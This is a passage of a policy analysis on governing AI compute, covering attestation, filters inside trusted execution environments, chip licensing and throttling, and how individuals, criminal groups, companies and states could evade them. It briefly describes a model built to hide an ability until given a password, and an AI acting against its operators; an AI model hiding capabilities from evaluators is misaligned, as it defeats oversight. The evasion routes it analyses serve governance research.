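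Signing makes a score harder to forge, but the score is only as informative as the test. The essay's author concedes that nobody knows how to determine reliably that a model is safe. With encryption, by contrast, engineers agree on what to check. Harack and colleagues also warn that a developer could build a model that hides an ability until it receives a password. Such a model could pass an attested test even if the test were run honestly on the right weights. Until there is an agreed test, a certifying body could vouch for a model's identity and its scores on named benchmarks, but not for its safety. MacCarthy's proposed certificates for hosting services have the same limitation.

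### Proof for the regulator, secrecy from the host

Engineers designed confidential computing to keep customers' data from the companies that run the machines. That aim conflicts with proposals for hosting services to screen their customers' prompts.

Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* shows a direct conflict between privacy and monitoring for abuse. Tinfoil hosts open-weight models in TEEs, and one reader who replied to the essay had used it to chat with Kimi K3. The company says it never captures the text of prompts or answers, even to monitor abuse. Cohere's *Security Model* describes an encrypted service that is meant to prevent anyone, including Cohere, from reading prompts during inference. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want such services, but fraudsters can rent them too.

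Such a host can still identify its customers and limit how much they use. Tinfoil keeps account and billing records, request logs and usage figures for each request. But it could not tell that a customer had reworded the same forbidden question 20 times unless software inside the protected area checked for this.

The conflict also arises outside TEEs. *FuseFSS* (2026) speeds up a method that keeps prompts confidential by dividing the computation between two servers. The paper acknowledges that cheaper private inference may make abuse harder to prevent, and suggests controlling access, limiting the rate of requests and auditing outputs at the authorised point where the system reveals them. Auditing there helps only if the auditor, not just the customer, can see the output.

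Confidential computing could also make it harder for a host or its staff to steal a closed model, a security benefit that a government might not want to lose. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes a design in which the company running the service can read neither the customer's data nor the model's weights. Since some accelerators do not fully support trusted execution environments, Anthropic is working on a version in which only a small trusted program handles decrypted data and passes it to the accelerator.

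### Putting the filter inside the protected area

The most direct way to reconcile the two purposes is to run the filter in the same TEE as the model. Software inside the TEE would decrypt the customer's prompt, check it, pass it to the model, check the answer and return it encrypted. An attestation report would let the regulator confirm that the filter was there, and let the customer confirm that the software never sent the text to the host. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly argues that preventing misuse might not require collecting personal data or monitoring chats if the rules applied to the inference process itself.

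Researchers have demonstrated parts of this design separately. Jin and colleagues built a working chatbot on the messaging service Telegram that proves its answers went through a filter, though responses took about a third longer. Their system does not hide prompts from the chatbot's developer. It also sends text to outside services for the main model and the filter model, so the proof covers the program that calls the filter but not the filter model's own computation. Biderman and colleagues demonstrated private chat on an attested GPU but did not test screening. Neither project combined a private model, a private filter and a proof that a regulator could check.

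OpenAI may be working on the same problem. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) cites a white paper that OpenAI published on 22 September, *Private Safety Processing Overview*. A company's claims about its own system would still need independent testing.

Even a complete system would have to either block or release the prompts it flagged. Blocking them inside the TEE keeps them private but leaves the host unable to investigate, while releasing them to the host's staff exposes innocent people whenever the filter is wrong. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the filter Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe examples and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. If one prompt in 1,000 were unsafe, those rates would produce 540 correct alerts and nearly 110,000 false ones per million prompts. A better filter would produce fewer false alerts. The software could also wait for several alerts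 from one account before releasing anything, but it would then have to keep a history of that account's behaviour inside the TEE.

Customers need to inspect the filter's code to know that it looks only for what the host has declared, but publishing the code also lets attackers practise against it offline. Jin and colleagues therefore warn that proving a filter ran does not prove safety. A host could keep the filter secret and have an auditor approve its fingerprint, but customers would then have to trust the auditor. Harack and colleagues call this the problem of who watches the watchers, and suggest that public tests might serve as a reference for judging secret ones.

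The strongest political objection is that a filter built to find weapon designs could later search for something else. One commenter on *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* warns that there is little distance between monitoring that preserves privacy and monitoring that destroys it. A reply points out that users of ordinary chatbots already share personal information with large companies and have little protection beyond the managers' fear of whistleblowers. Attestation would protect them better, because a new filter would have a new fingerprint that customers would notice. But if the law required every host to install the new filter, customers could avoid it only by running a model on their own machines.

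## Limiting what a chip can do

Attestation shows a regulator what a chip is running but does not stop the chip from running it. Some hardware-enabled mechanisms would slow the chip, block it from connecting to other chips or disable it if its owner broke a rule or let a licence lapse. These limits would also apply to people who run a downloaded model on their own machines, whatever country the model came from, because the circuits act on operations, data traffic and licences. So far the evidence for these limits comes from papers, simulations and early work on a prototype.

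### Counting operations against a licence

The simplest design works like a prepaid electricity meter:

1. A regulator signs a licence that allows a particular chip a fixed number of operations.
2. The chip checks the signature and adds that number to its allowance.
3. A counter reduces the allowance as the chip works.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new licence.

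Ansari describes a version from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. A 100-day job would then take more than 27 years. RAND compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay for them.

The cheapest way to build this is to adapt counters that chips already have. Nvidia's H100 counts operations, memory accesses and traffic on its links, so engineers would mainly need to add a maximum set by the licence. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a hostile owner, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia designed them for finding faults. An owner who altered the firmware could keep the chip running at full speed while its reports looked normal.

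Owners could also save up their allowances by leaving a chip idle and using the unused operations later, as *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) notes. A licence with an expiry date would prevent this, but the chip would need a clock that its owner could not turn back.

A counter on one chip also doesn't measure what other chips do. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second does about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days if it runs at 40% of that speed. If each licence allowed that much, about 32,000 chips could together complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP without any of them exceeding its allowance. To prevent this, the regulator would have to limit how many licences each owner received.

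### Thousands of small locks

If a chip relies on a single counter, an attacker who defeats it unlocks the whole chip. James Petrie has proposed spreading the licence check over thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. As Ansari describes the design, each block has its own allowance and generates its own random numbers, which help stop owners reusing old licences. Each block checks licences against a public key fixed in the hardware. When its allowance reaches zero, the block halts its piece of circuitry, and the resulting faults make the chip unusable.

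Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the cost in space would be at most

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%.

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors leaves little room for protection against physical attacks, such as sudden voltage changes that make a circuit skip a check. But even if the blocks were four times as large, they would add only 2% to the chip's transistor count.

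Attackers would have to disable a great many blocks to physically unlock one chip. A logical flaw is more dangerous, because an attack that works on one block would work on every block that shares its design. The blocks could also malfunction and stop a properly licensed chip. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, and any single failure stopped the chip, about 1% of chips would fail. Petrie's design is detailed, down to the number of logic gates, but it has not been built.

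### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie and colleagues propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), which puts the AI chip, its memory and a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can block, encrypt or sign it.

This design can count the operations used to produce a model even when the work is spread over many chips. Each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to its chip's intermediate results, recording how many operations produced them. The next processor adds its own chip's work to the total. If combining two results would take the total over the limit, the processor blocks the combination. The chips enforce the limit themselves, so the owner need not report anything to a regulator.

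The processor is programmable, so governments could agree on other rules later, such as limiting the size of the training data or requiring a model to pass a safety test before training continues. Petrie and colleagues also suggest encrypting a model's weights so that only FlexHEG chips can run them. A developer could then publish a model for anyone with such a chip to use, without letting them fine-tune away its safeguards. This would remove one of the main weaknesses of future open-weight models, but it wouldn't help with Kimi K3, whose weights are already in circulation without that protection.

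The enclosure would contain a mesh of conductors whose electrical properties change if someone cuts or drills through it. A battery would keep the sensors working when the chip had no power. If they detected an intrusion, the system would erase its keys and permanently disable the AI chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. IBM and Private Machines already sell devices that protect cryptographic keys and meet the highest American federal standard for this kind of security. AI chips produce far more heat and need much faster connections than these devices, so engineers would have to adapt the enclosures.

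Petrie and colleagues estimate that encrypting all traffic between chips would take about 3% of an H100's computing power:

900 billion bytes per second × 60 operations per byte ÷ 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second ≈ 3%

They call this an order-of-magnitude estimate, and they took the figure of 60 operations from Wikipedia and Anthropic's model Claude. The estimate leaves out the work of checking that nobody has altered the data. Encryption no longer looks like a serious obstacle, since Nvidia says its Vera Rubin NVL72 already encrypts the links within a rack. It is less certain how much passing everything through a guarantee processor would slow the chip, and Ansari found no published estimate.

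In August 2024 builders were making a prototype from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, but they did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had fabricated FlexHEG or Petrie's embedded blocks, or tested either against physical attacks.

A false alarm from an enclosure would destroy a working chip. If 0.1% of 100,000 enclosures gave a false alarm each year, the operator would lose 100 chips a year. A thief could also get unrestricted AI chips by intercepting them before the manufacturer sealed them in, unless each chip worked only with its own guarantee processor.

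Developers might also get round the limits without tampering with the hardware. A mixture-of-experts model contains several networks that each handle some of the inputs. Petrie and colleagues warn that because these networks exchange little data, a guarantee processor could mistake one of them for a complete small model. They expect that dividing a system into very small networks would make it perform worse, and suggest that regulators look for many similar training jobs running at the same time.

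### Limiting the links between chips

Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, so a government could limit the links between chips instead of the chips' speed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes two ways to do this. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer groups chips so that they can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the identity of the chips it connects to and accepts only a certain number, which a regulator can raise or lower.

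Petrie and colleagues would use such a limit as a minimum rule. They would exempt chips in small clusters from the more complicated checks, which would spare universities and small firms much of the burden. The limit would affect maintenance more than speed, because chips in large clusters break regularly and a fixed set needs a secure way to accept replacements. The adjustable cap would probably need encrypted links.

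One proposal, from a Bureau of Industry and Security request for comments, was to keep traffic outside a group of chips below one gigabyte a second. An H100's fast links can carry about 900 times as much. But Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training without restricting other scientific computing, and he rates limits built into the chip as speculative.

An owner could send data through the server's ordinary processor to avoid the restricted links, though this would slow training. An attacker might also tamper with a few devices and use them as bridges between groups, which would be much cheaper than altering every chip.

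Training methods that need little communication are a bigger threat. In the earlier example of two data centres training a model the size of Kimi K3, traffic averaged 4.5 gigabits (about 0.56 gigabytes) a second, which is below the proposed limit. If these methods start to work at the frontier, the limit could fail even if everyone complies with it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* expects licensing to be less affected, because a licence limits a chip's work however the chip communicates.

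Limits on links would do little to restrict the use of finished models. K3 fits on about 16 of Nvidia's B200 chips, so a group of 64 could run several copies. A limit low enough to prevent that would also stop ordinary businesses from running large models.

### Slowing AI work on demand

In July 2026, Ma and Forzani of Princeton University proposed a way to slow AI work while leaving the chip usable for other things, in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. AI chips depend heavily on fast access to memory, and the paper describes four controls that would restrict it. Three act on the cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares, by reducing its size, delaying its replies or limiting how often it sends them. The fourth limits access to the small memories beside the chip's cores.

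Researchers tested the controls in a detailed simulation of Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip. Language models work in two phases, first processing the prompt and then producing the answer piece by piece. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the first phase by 80% and the second by only 3%. Making the cache take eight times as long to return data mainly slowed the second phase. An authority that used the wrong control would therefore have almost no effect on the phase it wanted to limit.

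The effects were similar for calculations the same sizes as those in DeepSeek-V3 (China), Llama 3 (United States) and Mixtral (France). Five of six programs for graphics, scientific computing and similar tasks slowed down much less, and the exception also relied on the memory beside the cores. Switching off some of the cores, by contrast, slowed nearly every program.

The controls would add little circuitry to a chip. None needs more than about 10,700 extra flip-flops, which each store one bit, and they adapt techniques chip designers already use. The slowdown took full effect within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, a tiny fraction of a second. These results are encouraging, but they come from a simulation, and nobody has built a chip with the controls.

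An 80% slowdown makes a job take five times as long, and an owner with five times as many chips could make up the difference. Ma and Forzani also assume that nobody can alter the circuits, even with physical access to the chip. Their main concern is an AI system that acts against its operators, and they rely on a separate system to detect the danger and send a signed trigger.

If the trigger for limiting a chip came from outside, a hostile owner could try to block it to keep the chip running at full speed. A licence works better against such an owner because a chip that receives no renewal eventually stops. But a failure at the licensing authority could also stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

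### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares 20 mechanisms, including most of the safeguards in earlier sections. Seven monitor the use of compute, six verify what owners say about it, and seven enforce rules. He rates them on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale engineers use to describe how close an invention is to working in practice.

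| Rating | Readiness level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Customer identification, location checks in software |
| Requires research and development | 2–3 | Plausible, but no working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, FlexHEG, embedded off-switches |
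| Speculative | 1 | No clear way to build it | Link limits in the chip, approval of training runs by several parties' keys |

Some mechanisms have more than one rating because a simple version is ready before a secure one. Ansari based the ratings on his own reading of research published between 2022 and 2026. He rated the most advanced publicly documented version and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. He did not consult a panel of experts, and notes that secret or commercial work may be further ahead.

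Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least mature. Countries that distrust each other cannot rely on company records, so they need evidence or limits that the other side cannot easily tamper with. Four of the six mechanisms he puts at the centre of a treaty still need research: counting operations on the chip, FlexHEG, off-switches, and logs that would let inspectors replay parts of a training run. The other two, physical inspection and controls on chip factories and their equipment, are largely usable now. A treaty could therefore begin with inspections, although inspectors cannot watch every chip continuously.

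The ratings make a stronger case for research than for immediate legal requirements. Ansari advises governments to fund the missing technology before they pass laws that depend on it. Congressman Bill Foster wants a chip-licensing law, which would depend on a mechanism that Ansari places in the third row of the table.

In 2025, Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposed a way to encourage manufacturers to add security features without forcing them to. Each company in certain countries would be able to import only 200 H100-equivalent chips a year without a licence, but up to 1,700 if the chips had approved security features. The government has since repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained the exception Burga wanted to amend, but it could attach the same incentive to another rule. Burga would not use such features to justify exports to China or Russia, because a determined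 state might defeat any of them.

### Why chips already sold stay outside

Ansari cites a 2024 estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms. Enough chips with those mechanisms would take another four years to come into use. If work began at the start of 2027, wide deployment would come between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035. A few governments can impose such designs because chipmaking is concentrated, and Ansari thinks that this concentration could weaken by about 2032 or last until about 2036. If it weakened by about 2032 and deployment took until 2035, the mechanisms would arrive too late.

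The second wait is long because nobody can add circuits to a finished chip. A manufacturer can change the firmware of chips it has sold, and Petrie and colleagues discuss this as a faster but less secure option. They also suggest adding seals that would show tampering. But the owner would have to install the firmware or hand over the chip, which smugglers would not do.

Existing chips will also last for years. At the fault rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 98% of today's chips would still work after four years. Many owners will replace them sooner with faster ones, but they can sell the old ones.

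Petrie and colleagues point out that limiting new chips to clusters smaller than those anyone could build from old, unrestricted chips would achieve little. New limits would therefore become useful first for the largest training runs, as developers came to need more computing power than the old chips could supply. They would have the least effect on models like K3, which already run on existing hardware. They would also not cover chips from Chinese manufacturers unless China adopted the same rules.

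### The objection that a remote limit is a backdoor

A mechanism that lets a regulator stop a chip might let others stop it too. Anyone who stole the signing keys could issue licences for smuggled chips or, if the system accepted remote commands, shut down a competitor's data centre. A government could use the same power during a trade dispute. The extra processor in FlexHEG could be especially valuable to a spy because it has access to almost everything that enters or leaves the AI chip.

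Kellerman argues that American control over tracking and disabling chips would be "an enormous transfer of power to one actor". He compares it to rumours of a secret kill switch in the F-35, an American fighter aircraft that many allies fly. The aircraft have no such switch, but they depend on American maintenance, software updates and intelligence, which the United States could withhold. A chip that needs regular licences would create a similar dependence, even if nobody could send it a command to stop.

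Petrie and colleagues have several replies. One is to have the chip accept an update only if a minimum number of parties have signed it. If seven governments each held a key and five signatures were required, a thief would have to steal five keys, and no government could impose a new rule alone. However, any three governments could prevent renewal by refusing to sign, and losing three keys would have the same effect. Requiring more signatures would make the system harder to abuse but would also let fewer governments block renewal.

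To limit the damage from such a blockage, chips could always be allowed to return to a permanently approved basic rule, such as a maximum cluster size. Owners could then still use their chips in small groups. But they could also switch to the basic rule to avoid stricter ones, so it would have to prevent the most dangerous uses on its own.

Another reply is to publish the guarantee processor's design and software so that anyone can look for hidden functions. Published plans do not prove that a factory followed them, so Petrie and colleagues suggest scanning randomly selected processors, or using three from different manufacturers and following the majority when they disagree. This is a good answer for the guarantee processor, but the design of the AI chip beside it would remain secret.

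Offline licences address the fear of spying, because an owner can carry a licence or update to the chip on a storage device. The chip doesn't need to connect to the internet or send information to its manufacturer. Petrie and colleagues say that even a data centre with no outside connection could use FlexHEG. Offline delivery also stops an outsider from switching off a chip instantly, but it does not stop a government from withholding the next licence. If licences lasted three months, an owner denied a new one would have at most three months to find a solution.

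Petrie and colleagues also argue that a government could control its citizens' computing without special chips, by selling powerful processors only to licensed cloud companies and ordering them to watch their customers. That is true within its own borders, but a government has much less power over data centres abroad, and a licence in the chip would increase that power.

The replies answer concerns about theft and secret surveillance better than concerns about political dependence. Ansari rates remote disablement as speculative on political grounds, and notes that nobody has worked out in detail how several countries would share control. He also reports that Petrie and colleagues, in later work, consider fully automatic checking on the chip unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see it as "a violation of sovereignty". Buyers who object could look for other suppliers, but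 this would take time. Kellerman cites a forecast that Europe will make only 11.7% of the world's chips by 2030, short of its 20% target.

### Why a chip cannot recognise a harmful request

All these designs restrict the amount of computation, its type or the number of chips involved. The danger of a request lies in its meaning. A model with 70 billion parameters performs about two operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about

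2 × 70 billion × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP,

whether it explains how to repair a water pump or how to sabotage one. A 90-day licence for 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP would cover about 22 million such answers, and a criminal might need only one.

Lowering the limit would not separate harmful uses from harmless ones. Ansari cites research which found that small models can also pose serious risks, and that limits strict enough to block attacks using small models would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses. Ma and Forzani's controls can slow language models more than other programs, but they slow a doctor's questions as much as a fraudster's.

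FlexHEG comes closest to an exception, because its guarantee processor can see the data going into the chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a large AI model might one day perform the checks inside the enclosure. That model would do the same job as a hosting service's filter and have the same weaknesses. The hardware would make the filter harder to remove, but no more accurate.

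## What the safeguards can and cannot stop: individuals, criminal groups and states

Determined actors differ in how much compute they need and how they can get it, so a safeguard that stops a company may have no effect on a fraudster or a government. Ansari divides those who might attack hardware safeguards into three classes. Commercial actors want to avoid the cost of a licence or a duty to report. Well-resourced non-state actors, such as criminal groups, operate from countries that tolerate them. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and study it. He does not include individuals acting alone. They have little reason to attack a chip, because no hardware safeguard applies to a model on a home computer.

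### Making tampering evident

Ansari argues that protection in a chip does not have to be unbreakable. For commercial and non-state actors, it should make breaking a rule cost more than obeying it. A state's attack on its own chips should leave traces that others can find later. Ansari takes this standard from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses accounts, inspections and remote cameras to check that countries do not divert nuclear material. These measures make it likely that someone will notice if a government removes material, though they cannot physically prevent it.

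A commercial actor would mainly look for weaknesses in software. Chips such as Nvidia's H100 already have some defences, including a check that the manufacturer signed their firmware. But Nvidia designed these defences to protect cloud customers from each other, and they do not protect a chip from an owner who opens it. A well-resourced criminal group could physically attack a few chips. A state could do far more to any one chip, but Ansari thinks that altering thousands one by one would be too expensive even for a state. He thinks the more serious risk is that a state might insert a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

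Inspectors could check a random sample of chips for tampering by cutting some open or comparing them with a register, but they would need to recognise an altered chip.

This standard works better against companies than against criminals. Suppose a chip licence costs $1,000 a year and defeating the lock costs $5,000. A company that replaces its chips every four years would pay $4,000 for the licence, so it saves money by complying. A criminal group that would be refused a licence cannot choose to comply, so it compares the $5,000 with what it expects to earn. Evidence of tampering is also useful only if somebody inspects the chip in time to respond. That is plausible for a training run that lasts months, but not for an attack that takes an afternoon.

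### How much compute it takes to run Kimi K3

The second premise of the argument for neutral safeguards was that dangerous use needs a substantial amount of compute. Kimi K3 is a useful test because it is both very large and close to the frontier. According to the company's announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), its weights are in a four-bit format. They therefore take up

2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 terabytes.

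An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so about ten would hold the weights:

1,400 gigabytes ÷ 141 gigabytes ≈ 9.9.

According to the National Law Review, the American limit of November 2026 (about 330 B200s) is equivalent to about 758 H200s, so ten H200s are little more than 1% of that limit.

The calculation leaves out the extra numbers that four-bit formats usually store for scaling the weights, and the working memory a model needs for the text it is processing, which can reach a million tokens for K3. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a set of instructions for a widely used program that runs models, estimated a minimum of 1,680 gigabytes before Moonshot published the weights. That would take 12 H200s. Because these chips normally come in servers of eight, the instructions use two linked servers, with 16 chips in total. Newer chips have more memory, and the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi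 K3*, lists a single Dell server with Nvidia B300s as compatible.

Memory also does not determine speed. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running models, reports that K3 produced about 113 tokens a second when handling one request at a time. Adding a small model that guesses several tokens ahead, which K3 then checks all at once, raised this to about 423. Even at the lower speed, K3 would produce 9.8 million tokens a day, or nearly 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. One copy is therefore enough for a person who reads the answers, and for many automated attacks.

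Serving many users takes much more hardware. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for K3, because the model runs more efficiently when many chips share the work. LMSYS reached 2,633 tokens a second per chip in a setup designed for high volume. At that rate, 64 chips would process about 14.6 billion tokens a day. A company just below the American limit could run 47 copies on H200s, using 16 chips for each. A state that wanted thousands of copies would need a large data centre.

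Fine-tuning a model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain it, according to research cited by Ansari. LMSYS has fine-tuned K3 in its four-bit form, using the same chips for training and for generating answers. In 12 hours, K3's score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. Someone could use the same technique for a harmful purpose, and safeguards aimed at the original training run would not stop them.

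Running a model close to the frontier takes one or two servers. Few individuals could afford to buy them, but a criminal group could rent them, and a regulator looking for unusually large customers would not notice a rental that small.

### Smaller models and older machines

Many harmful tasks, such as writing fraudulent messages, do not need a model as capable as K3. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, which fits in the memory of a well-equipped personal computer. Gomes cites Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, which became available in February 2026 with smaller models, official instructions and compressed versions for running them locally. He concludes that people without powerful hardware increasingly have meaningful access to open-weight models.

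Some people hope to run the largest models on old equipment too. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, an unverified post on Hugging Face, proposes using an older two-processor server and a graphics processor. This is conceivable because K3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token. At four bits per parameter, the machine has to read about 52 gigabytes per token. If it could read 300 gigabytes a second from memory, it would produce at most six tokens a second, and a 1,000-token answer would take about three minutes. That is too slow for an agent that has to take thousands of steps, but bearable for someone with a few questions.

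The danger also depends on how capable the available models are. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports two assessments by CAISI, the US government's testing centre. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and in July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, estimates that China's best models are six and a half months behind across dozens of tests.

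These are overall figures, and the gap in hacking ability could be larger or smaller. On Moonshot's own coding benchmark, which includes some cybersecurity tasks, K3 scored 72.9, compared with 76.9 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 64.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The closed models' safeguards affected the results. Fable 5 refused or fell back to a substitute on 14 of the 80 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10. A company's test of its own product is weak evidence of relative ability, but this one does illustrate that an attacker may get more help from a slightly weaker model that answers than from a stronger one that refuses.

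The hardware needed for a given ability is also falling, though the best evidence concerns prices. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that hardware costs decline by about 30% a year. Over the 23 months in which the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold, cheaper hardware would account for only a factor of two:

1 ÷ 0.7^(23/12) ≈ 2.

The remaining factor of 140 must have come from other causes, such as smaller models, better software and lower profit margins. Gomes also cites Epoch AI, which found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. These rates do not convert directly into numbers of chips. But if the memory needed for K3's present abilities halved each year, 1,680 gigabytes would shrink to about 53 gigabytes in five years, an amount some personal computers can already hold.

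The premise is therefore true for training a frontier model and for running one at very large scale. It is only weakly true for running a single copy of the best open-weight model, and false for uses for which a small model is enough.

### A lone individual

An individual might want to defraud people, harass someone, write malware or, in the worst case, get help with a biological weapon. Most such people would begin with a hosted model, because it costs little and needs no technical skill. Hosted models have filters and account monitoring, which can block requests and leave evidence for the police.

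Someone who runs a small model at home avoids all of these safeguards, including location checks and chip licences, which are designed for data-centre chips. If the person needs a stronger model, they could rent 16 H200s for a weekend for about $2,300, assuming a price of $3 an hour each. The provider would have a name and a payment record, which might help investigators afterwards, but the rental would be much too small to trigger a report.

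Most of the barriers the person still faces are outside AI. Fraudsters need a way to receive money, and someone who wants to make a weapon needs materials and practical skill. Governments can strengthen those barriers without knowing which model a person used.

### A criminal group

A criminal group usually wants to make money repeatedly. It might use a model to write convincing messages in many languages or to search for weaknesses in software. One or two servers would be enough at first, and the group could add more as its income grew.

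Filters at hosting services would raise the group's costs if it ran a private copy of K3 to avoid them. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output. A private copy running continuously at 113 tokens a second would produce about 293 million tokens in a month, which Moonshot would sell for about $4,400. Renting 16 H200s for that month at the assumed price would cost nearly $35,000, about eight times as much. The difference would shrink if the group sent many requests at once, and a profitable group could afford the extra cost anyway.

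Customer identification would force the group to use a front company or a stolen identity, which costs money and creates witnesses. However, its rental would look like a start-up's, and usage records could not reveal what it asked the model. Limits built into chips would probably exempt such small clusters, and chips already in use lack them. Ansari's concern about physical attacks by non-state groups would matter only if unrestricted chips became scarce, because a group that can rent an ordinary server has no reason to break into a protected one.

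### A company that wants to avoid the rules

Infrastructure-level safeguards are strongest against a company that might hide a training run to save money, avoid a safety test or reach the market sooner. Frontier training needs thousands of chips for months, so it creates bills and contracts and uses a lot of power. The company also has assets that a court can seize, customers it does not want to lose and employees who may report it.

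A company can often avoid a compute threshold without hiding anything. Ansari reports four loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can improve an existing model by fine-tuning it, transfer abilities from a larger model, enlarge a model after its first training, or let a finished model use more compute for each answer. For example, a company could train a large model that it never releases, then use that model's answers to train a smaller one that falls below the threshold.

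A regulator could count the larger model's compute towards the smaller one's total. Ansari notes that Casper and colleagues have proposed accounting standards for such cases but acknowledge that technical ambiguities would still leave loopholes. Testing what the released model can do would avoid some of these disputes, because the result would not depend on how the company had divided its training.

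### States

A government needs little hardware to misuse K3. Its intelligence service could run a copy on two servers that no foreign regulator would see. Safeguards on compute matter more if a state wants to train a better model, run thousands of copies, or secretly exceed a limit it has agreed to.

**Domestic chips.** The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. That is a severe disadvantage for a country that wants to run many experiments and serve many users, but a government can concentrate what it has on a single project. The largest Chinese model released by October 2026 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. With chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second at 40% of full speed, a 100-day run would need

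2 × 10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 × 8.64 million) ≈ 5,800 chips.

China would need more chips if each one were slower or failed more often. Researchers disagree about how close its manufacturers are to catching up. Ansari cites one assessment that China is "generations behind" in key areas such as advanced lithography, and another that some domestic chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Both could be right, because China could design good chips without being able to make them in large numbers. A third assessment is that self-sufficiency is "years if not decades away".

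Chinese companies can also design chips and have foreign factories make them. National Law Review explains that the November rule restricts this by giving factories fewer ways to treat a chip as uncontrolled and by tying a licence requirement to the designer. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own industry, while lenient ones allow persistent evasion. The model helps explain the trade-off, but it cannot show whether current policy is too strict or too lenient.

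**Data centres outside allied law.** A government decides which checks apply to data centres on its territory. It can refuse inspections, ignore foreign certificates and order its cloud companies not to share records. Data centres in China had about 15% of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in Epoch AI's 2025 figures. Even a perfectly enforced rule on foreign rentals would leave about four fifths of China's AI compute untouched, based on ChinaTalk's November estimate of how much China rents. Other controls may still affect how China obtains and replaces the chips that provide the rest.

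If a state has signed a treaty, inspectors may be able to check declared sites and look for signs of tampering. Without a treaty, other countries must rely on satellites, informants and other intelligence. They can estimate how much power a building uses more easily than they can tell what its chips are doing.

**Training at many sites.** Ansari cites a 2025 finding that start-ups had trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. The sites training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, which makes the traffic harder to recognise. K3 has 280 times as many parameters as the largest of these models, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier models.

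Splitting a training run into smaller jobs gets harder as the run grows. Ansari reports a calculation by the research organisation RAND that the training of BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory be split into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 10,000 jobs of that size. A state could use fewer, larger sites within its own borders, where it would not need to deceive the cloud company and would have to hide the sites only from other governments.

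Ansari also discusses Mueller's argument that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. This is convincing for small jobs, which resemble countless others, but less so for frontier training, which still needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power, wherever they are. Ansari accepts that if distributed training continues to improve, large runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade.

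### Which export controls still work after publication

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. He begins with the American order of 12 June 2026, which required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

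National Law Review adds that the government made an exception for certain trusted partners on 26 June, and that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. A letter to Moonshot could not switch off the copies of K3 on other people's machines. Just Security also objects that export controls on open models do little about misuse at home, since domestic users don't need the model to be exported.

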